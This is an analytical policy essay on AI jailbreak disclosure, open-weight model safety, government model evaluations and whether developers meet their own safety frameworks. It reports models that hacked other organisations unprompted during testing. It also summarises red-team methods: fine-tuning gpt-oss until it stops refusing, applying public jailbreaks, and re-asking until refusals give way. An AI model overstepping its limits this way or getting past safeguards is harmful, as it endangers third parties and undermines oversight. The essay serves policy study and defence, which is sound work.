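Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks a developer's terms of use. Many companies promise not to take legal action against people who report security flaws in good faith, but those promises may not cover jailbreaks if the company excludes them from its reporting programme. A researcher who signs a bounty agreement avoids some of the legal risk but may never be allowed to discuss the finding. If the researcher publishes it instead, criminals can use it before the developer has a fix.

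Developers have reasons to discourage reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could later help victims prove negligence. Acknowledging a universal jailbreak would also embarrass a company that advertises its safeguards. Fear of a lawsuit could explain why xAI ignored the report, but an understaffed inbox would explain it equally well, and the jailbreak could remain unfixed in either case.

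Working prompts and the answers they produce can be dangerous, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that non-disclosure agreements should cover them. But they want researchers to be able to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and to warn governments and other affected companies. They also want developers to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year, and let an independent expert hear appeals.

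Companies already share some information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement its member firms signed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to disclose how much they use it. The agreement doesn't give outside researchers a place to send reports.

#### A clearing house for jailbreaks

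For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organization that would receive reports, rate their severity, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would have a limited time to fix the problem. The researcher could then publish and collect a reward funded by the companies. The organization would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks it received and how long each developer took to fix them. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

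Under this arrangement, Anthropic and the government would have received Amazon's report at the same time, along with a severity rating from someone who worked for neither of them. Officials could still have suspended Fable 5, but they would have had to explain why they disagreed with the rating.

The organization would have to be very secure, since a collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be worth stealing. It would also need the developers' trust. After what happened to Fable 5, a company might worry that any report passed to the government could lead to its product being taken off the market, and governments may be unwilling to promise that this won't happen.

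In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. Developers don't have to respond to these reports.

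## What do the frameworks ask of models that anyone can download?

Anthropic could suspend Claude Fable 5 and train a new classifier for it because people reached the model only through services that Anthropic and its partners controlled. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the model's weights, the parameters that determine how it responds. Anyone can then download, run and alter a copy. Jailbreak resistance protects much less in this case, because someone who can alter the model doesn't need to jailbreak it. The developer can learn more by training the model for misuse before release and measuring how dangerous it becomes, as OpenAI did in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, its larger open-weight model.

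### Which safeguards survive a download

Three of the four layers of safeguards work outside the model. Whoever runs a downloaded copy can leave out the classifiers, and the developer can't monitor the conversations or choose the users. The fourth layer, refusal training, is part of the weights and comes with the download, but further training can undo it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that a very small amount of retraining can also reverse "unlearning", which is meant to make a model resist harmful modification. People have already retrained many open-weight models to carry out harmful tasks or to stop refusing them.

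The developer can't correct a mistake either. It can publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may be harder to undo, since an attacker would have to teach the model what it never learned. Bengio and colleagues cite recent evidence for this. But when OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biological datasets used to train gpt-oss, the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that cut. The two findings are compatible, because the remaining half still contained a lot of biology for the model to learn.

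A downloaded model's refusals still matter to users who don't want to remove them, such as a hospital running its own copy. Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, whose tracker found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate, told reporters that these users want reasonable behaviour by default, according to iAfrica.

### What the frameworks imply for released weights

The EU's Code of Practice is the most explicit of the frameworks. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" under attack, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". This wording probably does not excuse open-weight models, even though nobody can expect their safeguards to last. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Code lists both the release strategy and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as possible sources of risk, and it requires signatories to interpret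 every measure in light of the aim of reducing risk.

The Code also comes close to requiring misuse training. It tells testers to match realistic attackers and names fine-tuning as one method. A realistic attacker can retrain a model whose weights are public, so testers should too.

One safeguard the Code suggests is to delay releasing the weights. The delay gives the developer time to see how people misuse the hosted version and defenders time to prepare, but the developer still loses control of the model once the weights are released. The Code's last resort, withdrawal or recall, would remove the official download but not the copies people already have.

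OpenAI's Preparedness Framework accepts three claims about the safeguards on a dangerous model: robustness, usage monitoring and trust-based access. None of them holds once the weights are public. The developer is left with an inability argument, that the model cannot give enough help to cause severe harm even after an attacker has retrained it. If the model could give that much help, the framework's logic would seem to rule out releasing the weights.

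For a downloadable model, the safety case in Google DeepMind's framework and the mitigations in Meta's would both have to hold for copies that users had altered.

The companies' published tests have not always matched this logic. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cite the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as cases where developers estimated harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. The researchers object that this measures the model as released, while a determined attacker would use a modified one.

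### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss for misuse

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with expert knowledge of machine learning, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build an equally capable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, which barely affected its general abilities. They then trained one version further on specialist biology material, giving it a web browser during training, and another on 264 puzzles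 from hacking contests.

The biology results show why refusal rates are a poor guide to how dangerous an open model is. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version beat the human experts' score of about 20 per cent, though it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

To judge whether the retrained gpt-oss had reached the High threshold, the researchers compared it with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, the two were about equal on average.

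In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, because the original model had never refused the hacking tasks and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Neither version could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. Retries would have helped on the puzzles, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

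OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most biology tests. The retrained version was usually the best of the open models, by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

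#### How far to trust the result

OpenAI's researchers did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added, which is an error on the cautious side. Their finding that gpt-oss stays below High is less secure. They used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and did not give the model further pretraining on the biology data that had been filtered out, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of it than they did.

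That matters more for an open model than for a hosted one. If somebody discovers a better training method next year, OpenAI can add safeguards to a hosted model but not to the copies of gpt-oss already in use. A developer should therefore want a wide margin between its worst-case result and the threshold, and o3 is only a rough guide to how wide that margin was. A month before the study appeared, OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT Agent model as High in biology.

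The study still appears to be the fullest public example of its kind, although open models have become much more capable since. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued.

### Added risk and total risk

OpenAI's second question concerns marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. Heron, the invented model with a biology threshold, shows how much this risk depends on the baseline. Safeguards that took an attacker 400 hours to defeat reduced Heron's added risk to one expected success per 1,000 years, within the company's limit of two. If the company published the weights, one skilled person could remove the refusals and share the modified model. Nobody else would have to spend the 400 hours, and the added risk would return to 15 expected successes per 1,000 years.

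If an equally capable model without working safeguards were already available for download, there would be 20 successes per 1,000 years even without Heron, rather than five, so publishing Heron would add none.

This reasoning is sound for a single release but can go badly wrong over a series of them. If ten new models each raise the expected number of successes by one, every developer stays within its limit of two, but the total rises by ten. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. A less careful clause in the EU's Code exempts developers from the commitment to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

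### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate them. CAISI has published several assessments, including two in July 2026, so the administration's June instruction to stop publishing evidently did not cover every report on Chinese models.

| Published | Chinese models | American models compared on safeguards | Result on safeguards |
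|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Drawn from GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests; American models answered 8% |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | None | No jailbreak result |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2, with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 | GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests but answered more biology questions than the American models |
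| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | None | Safeguards did not stop offensive cyber work |

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which covers the first evaluation, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. It still answered 94 per cent of "overtly malicious" requests when testers added a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The choice of grading method is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But NIST gives one figure for the American models without saying which of the four it covers. A separate figure for gpt-oss would have been the fairest comparison, because gpt-oss is open-weight like the DeepSeek models, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are hosted and their developers can add classifiers.

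The announcement also had a political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. That is a reason to want the comparison explained in full, though it does not make the figures wrong.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company, that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it appeared in June. For the cyber test, CAISI used 30 clearly malicious requests, each sent in a single message. It tried them on each model without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. It also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained.

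GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, with or without a jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It resisted public jailbreaks better than the other Chinese models appeared to, but with only 30 requests, a single answer changes the rate by more than three percentage points. When CAISI asked the model to develop working exploits in ten longer tasks, with no openly malicious wording, it never refused, so its cyber refusals apparently depended heavily on the request being openly malicious.

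CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 but much more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The test measured whether the models complied and how much they wrote, not whether their answers were correct.

#### Is the comparison fair?

CAISI tested the American models through their developers' services, with the public safeguards on, including any classifiers. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding any safeguards. The comparison is therefore between complete American products and Chinese models alone, so it can't show whose refusal training is better. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have blocked more requests.

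This set-up is reasonable because CAISI tested each model in a form that an attacker could get, and an attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 will not add a classifier to block harmful requests. The comparison is a fair measure of how easily people can misuse the models in those forms, but not of how carefully the companies trained them. To compare the training, CAISI could test the American models with their classifiers off, or test GLM-5.2 against an American open-weight model.

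CAISI's set-up understates the danger of the Chinese models. It left their trained refusals in place, so the results give a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. A worst-case test like OpenAI's would have removed the refusals first.

#### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI tested its hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the offensive work. The institutes did not publish how often the model complied when jailbroken, and the testers evidently had little need for jailbreaks.

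Testers gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network and told it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this result doesn't meet OpenAI's definition of High, which describes attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Even so, gpt-oss had failed on much simpler simulated networks less than a year earlier.

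Moonshot then released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. A licence may deter companies that fear a lawsuit, but not criminals.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release point to benefits that hosted models can't fully match. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists several: users can keep confidential data on their own computers, adapt the model to a particular job, and rely on a version that the developer can't change or discontinue. Researchers can study the weights directly, as one AISI team does. Retraining can also strengthen a model's safeguards. Ticong reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Huawei claims blocks nearly all common threats.

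The other argument for release is that holding back a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. This argument is strongest for a developer that is catching up, but it fails for a developer releasing the most capable open model, because no equivalent is available yet.

UK AISI argues that publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well in hacking tests as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

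Defenders can use those months to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. UK AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the much larger jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

The online policy journal Just Security published a proposal for American testing standards that would cover jailbreaks and apply equally to open and closed models. Any model that passed "would be considered safe", and the article claims that no Chinese model would come close. A jailbreak test alone would be much too easy on open models, because an attacker could retrain one the day after it passed. A better standard would require developers to test a model in the most dangerous form an attacker could realistically give it. This would mean testing the complete system against skilled jailbreakers if the model is hosted,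 or testing a copy retrained for misuse if its weights are open. The retrained copy would have to stay within a fixed limit on danger and would also be compared with the models already available.

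## Do released models meet the standards their developers set?

Fixed limits are rare in developers' own frameworks. Of the five large American developers compared here, only xAI has published one for dangerous requests, and the June 2026 version of its framework omits it. Without a limit, testers can show that a model's safeguards are weak, but they can hardly show that its developer broke a promise. Even for xAI, whether a model met the limit depends on whether the limit applied to plain requests or to jailbreaks, which the company did not specify.

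### Five developers' promises and the evidence

| Developer | Clause | Best available measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round; four private teams found none of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria | Cannot be judged: the standard is too vague |
| Anthropic | Protections "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" (2025 policy) | Testers found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 before release, and FAR.AI found none in July 2026 | Cannot be judged: the standard sets no level of attack, though the evidence is favourable |
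| Google DeepMind | An adequate safety case for a model at a critical capability level (2025 framework) | FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cannot be judged: the standard is too vague |
| Meta | Remaining risk no higher than "moderate" (2025 framework) | None comparable; FAR.AI did not test Meta's models | Cannot be judged: no suitable test |
| xAI, if the limit covers plain requests | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries (December 2025) | Grok 4.5 answered 15 of FAR.AI's 360 plain requests at least once in ten tries | Met, on FAR.AI's questions |
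| xAI, if the limit covers jailbreaks | The same | Ten jailbreaks each got Grok 4.3 to answer at least three quarters of FAR.AI's biology requests | Not met |
| xAI, later framework | Risks acceptable, with "a margin of security" (June 2026) | FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 | Cannot be judged: the standard is too vague |

OpenAI's framework doesn't require a model to be hard to jailbreak, because it also accepts monitoring or restricted access as protection. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 therefore show that one kind of protection was weak, not that the remaining risk was too high. OpenAI's promises about procedure are easier to check. It said it would publish information about the safeguards on any model above its High threshold, and it did so for both GPT-5.6 and Astra.

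Anthropic has the strongest evidence of the five. Thousands of hours of failed attacks on Fable 5 would support a claim that its protections withstand persistent misuse. But Anthropic reported the number of hours itself, and it released Fable 5 under a later version of its policy.

Meta is the hardest to assess because outsiders have published little about how well its models withstand attack. The table does not distinguish between a developer that no one has tested and one with a vague standard, although a lack of testing is much easier to fix than a vague standard.

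### Does xAI's limit conflict with hundreds of jailbreaks?

xAI (2025) introduced the limit in August 2025, and xAI (2025) repeated it word for word in a new framework dated 30 December. The limit covers less than FAR.AI's total of 448 jailbreaks might suggest. xAI measured its answer rate on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, some harmless and some restricted, which it developed with SecureBio. A jailbreak that works only on questions about explosives, nuclear material or hacking cannot breach a limit on biology and chemistry. xAI set no such limit for cyberattacks. It relied on its "basic refusal policy" there, because outside assessments had found its models less capable than a human professional.

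#### If the limit covers plain requests

On this reading, Grok 4.5 probably meets the 5 per cent limit. It answered 15 of FAR.AI's 360 plain requests at least once in ten tries. Its average answer rate per attempt is therefore between 0.4 per cent, if it answered each of the 15 only once, and 4.2 per cent, if it answered them every time.

These requests cover five domains, and only 144 concern biology or chemistry. To exceed the limit on those alone, Grok would have had to answer at least eight of them nearly every time. That is unlikely, since the *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every model refused almost every plain chemistry request, and Grok's filters blocked most of the plain biology requests. But xAI's own questions are private and may be harder or easier than FAR.AI's.

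#### If the limit covers jailbreaks

FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it gets answers to at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain. That is 75 per cent, or 15 times xAI's limit of 5 per cent. Even a jailbreak that only just met this cut-off in chemistry and got no answers in biology would get answers to 54 of the 144 requests across both domains, or 37.5 per cent, which is still well above xAI's limit.

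Grading errors are too small to explain that gap. FAR.AI's graders had their highest false-positive rate in chemistry, where they counted 7.6 per cent of failed attacks as successful. Even if all 72 attempts had failed, that rate would produce only five or six false successes.

A better objection is that FAR.AI and xAI restrict different things. In chemistry, xAI's list focuses on chemical weapons and their precursors, while FAR.AI also asked about corrosive substances and toxic industrial chemicals. A universal jailbreak can fail on up to 18 requests, and those might include many of the ones xAI cares about most, because filters recognize the most extreme requests more easily. The true rate on xAI's questions could therefore be much lower, but it would have to be at least seven times lower to bring the model within the limit.

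Grok 4.5 has no known universal biology jailbreak, but it could still fail xAI's standard in that field. An attack that obtained four of the 72 biology answers would have an answer rate of 5.6 per cent, which is above xAI's limit but far below FAR.AI's cut-off for a universal jailbreak.

#### Which reading did xAI intend?

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a commentary in AI Lab Watch's newsletter, points out that xAI never specified whether its limit applied with or without jailbreaks. It adds that the plan would be "on the right track but not effective" even if the limit applied with jailbreaks.

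The more natural reading seems to be that xAI's limit covers only questions asked without jailbreaks. xAI described a fixed set of questions and an answer rate on it, and did not mention adding attacks. In a separate passage on jailbreaks, it promised to "continually evaluate and improve robustness" but gave no figure. On this reading, FAR.AI's results probably don't conflict with the limit, but only because the limit doesn't apply to jailbreaks.

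A useful limit has to apply to the best attack that testers can find, since attackers will use that one. Adding the words "under attack" would not have fixed the clause, because a model could still pass on its average answer rate. If testers tried 1,000 random attacks, and 63 obtained three quarters of the answers while the rest obtained none, the average would be 4.7 per cent. A model with 63 universal jailbreaks would therefore pass.

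#### Which version was in force?

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June no longer contains the figure. xAI must now judge each risk acceptable before releasing a model publicly, based on test results, human red-teaming and the strength of its safeguards. In some ways xAI takes jailbreaks more seriously in the new version, which names them as a particular focus and commits the company to testing its cyber safeguards against both public and unpublished methods. But the framework sets no passing score for those tests, so a model could do badly on them and still be released if xAI judged the overall risk acceptable.

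Grok 4.3 was the latest public version when FAR.AI began testing in the week of 29 June, so xAI had almost certainly released it under the December framework. If that framework's limit covered jailbreaks, Grok 4.3 exceeded it. By FAR.AI's second round of testing, in the week of 13 July, xAI had released Grok 4.5, probably under the new framework, which sets no numerical limit.

It is unclear whether xAI's June framework replaces the December version, which contained the only numerical limit on dangerous answers. xAI wrote in December that its framework complied with California's SB 53. The June version uses the vocabulary of the EU's Code of Practice and does not mention the Californian law. If the December version still applies in California, so does the limit. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, if xAI replaced that version, it had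 to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days, and it would be hard to argue that removing the limit was immaterial.

### Google DeepMind has no number to break

FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same four domains as for Grok 4.5. But these results cannot show that Google DeepMind violated its framework.

To show that Google broke its own rules, a critic would first have to establish that Gemini had reached a critical capability level in a field where the jailbreaks worked, since the framework calls for no safety case below that level. The critic would then have to show that the safety case was inadequate, a judgement the framework leaves to an internal governance body. Google could therefore accept all 249 of FAR.AI's jailbreaks as genuine and still maintain that it had followed the framework.

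If Google DeepMind published the claims on which a safety case depended, outsiders could check them against test results. For example, if it had claimed that a skilled attacker would need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak for chemistry, FAR.AI's cheap automated search would have been strong evidence against that claim, even though the framework itself contains no such number.

The comparison is rather unfair to xAI, which looks worse partly because it once published a figure that a test could contradict. Google avoids the same charge because its wording is vaguer, but that wording doesn't make Gemini any safer. SB 53 gives developers a legal reason to leave such figures out, but nobody outside xAI knows whether that is why it removed its own.

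### The AI Safety Index and other ratings

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine AI developers. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using published documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then graded each company from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

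| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |

The experts' main complaint about the frameworks supports the verdicts above. They want OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numbers. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. They gave xAI little credit for its numerical limit because they found no procedure linking a breach to a release decision. They also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause, which one expert called a "moving goalpost".

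The index shows reasonably well how seriously a company takes safety, but it is a poor guide to how well its models resist jailbreaks. None of its 37 indicators explicitly measures jailbreak resistance, so Google DeepMind's C does not reflect Gemini's 249 jailbreaks. The closest indicators are a group of general safety benchmarks and questions about whether the company runs bug bounties and invites outside testers. Others cover whistleblowing, watermarks and whether the company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence.

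The evidence also stops at 3 June, before Fable 5, GPT-5.6, xAI's new framework and FAR.AI's tests came out. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven experts broadly agreed or whether a C is the average of a B and a D.

Other assessments also don't check models against their developers' commitments. The 2025 study of all twelve company frameworks graded the commitments but not the models, and METR compares the wording of the twelve policies without grading them. FAR.AI ranks models by how they behave, without considering what their developers promised.

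### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 shows how vague wording can protect a company. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI appeared not to have added them.

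OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It wrote in its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Fortune reported that OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

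The allegation concerned misalignment, not jailbreaks. A complaint about jailbreaks would be even harder to prove, because OpenAI's promise on them is vaguer than the disputed clause. OpenAI also explained how it interpreted that ambiguous clause only when it released the model the clause was meant to govern, so nobody could have held the company to that interpretation beforehand.

### Which enforcement powers have been used?

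| Power | Who holds it | Public record of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information from a developer | European Commission | Used since August 2026 |
| Evaluate a model directly | European Commission | None |
| Restrict a model's access to the market | European Commission | None |
| Fine a developer up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | None |
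| Seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | California attorney general | None |
| Restrict access through export controls | US government | Used against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. They include evaluating a model before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). That could matter a great deal for jailbreaks, because the Commission would not have to rely on the developer's own red team.

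So far the European Commission's AI Office has only requested information from developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, so the companies that received it may well have had to describe their jailbreak testing. The Commission did not name those companies. Another set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. If the answers on safety are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself.

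The Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the hacks their models had carried out during testing. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. These cases concern models that attacked other organizations without being told to, so even a fine would not establish how well a model must resist jailbreaks.

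Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, thinks a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. That would be a stricter test than the Code of Practice, which, like the companies' own frameworks, allows such a release if safeguards make the risk acceptable.

California's powers are weaker. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private citizens cannot sue a developer for failing to comply, so a group like the Midas Project can only publish its complaint and hope that the attorney general acts. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for these companies, whereas a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a European fine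 of up to €300 million.

SB 53 also does not require developers to report every serious jailbreak. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include stolen model weights, loss of control that hurts someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. They do not include a universal jailbreak that a tester finds and nobody exploits. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that California officials recommended new legislation in November with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, but these are only proposals.

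Fable 5 is the only model that a government has forced off the market over a jailbreak. The government used export controls and did not claim that the developer had broken its own framework. No model did better than Fable 5 in FAR.AI's later tests. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have hundreds of universal jailbreaks between them but have faced no known penalty.

### How the developers answer

One of developers' replies to the charge that jailbreaks prove their safeguards inadequate is that the safeguards come in layers. xAI describes "redundant layers of safeguards" that slow a user down at the critical steps towards a weapon, and OpenAI's framework likewise allows monitoring to make up for weak refusals. This is a fair answer to a test that attacks only one layer. It is less persuasive against FAR.AI's tests, which used the companies' public services with any filters in place, so each successful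 attack got past both the refusal training and the filters. FAR.AI did not test whether a company would later notice a pattern of attacks and close the attacker's account, though account closures would help mainly against long hacking campaigns.

Another reply is that a jailbreak found in testing has not harmed anyone. Anthropic argued along these lines over Fable 5, and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind made a related point about FAR.AI's results. Both are right that a count of jailbreaks does not measure harm. But the frameworks exist to prevent rare disasters, and a developer that waited for one before admitting its safeguards had failed would defeat their purpose. The argument also does not apply to xAI's limit, which concerned only how often a model answered.

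Developers also warn that publishing too much about their safeguards would help attackers. xAI reserves the right to redact its publications to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property, and says it may show unredacted versions to vetted red teams or government agencies. This argument is weak for a numerical limit. xAI published its own figure of 20 for about ten months, and knowing it gave nobody a way past Grok's safeguards. FAR.AI got past them mostly with techniques adapted from other public sources.
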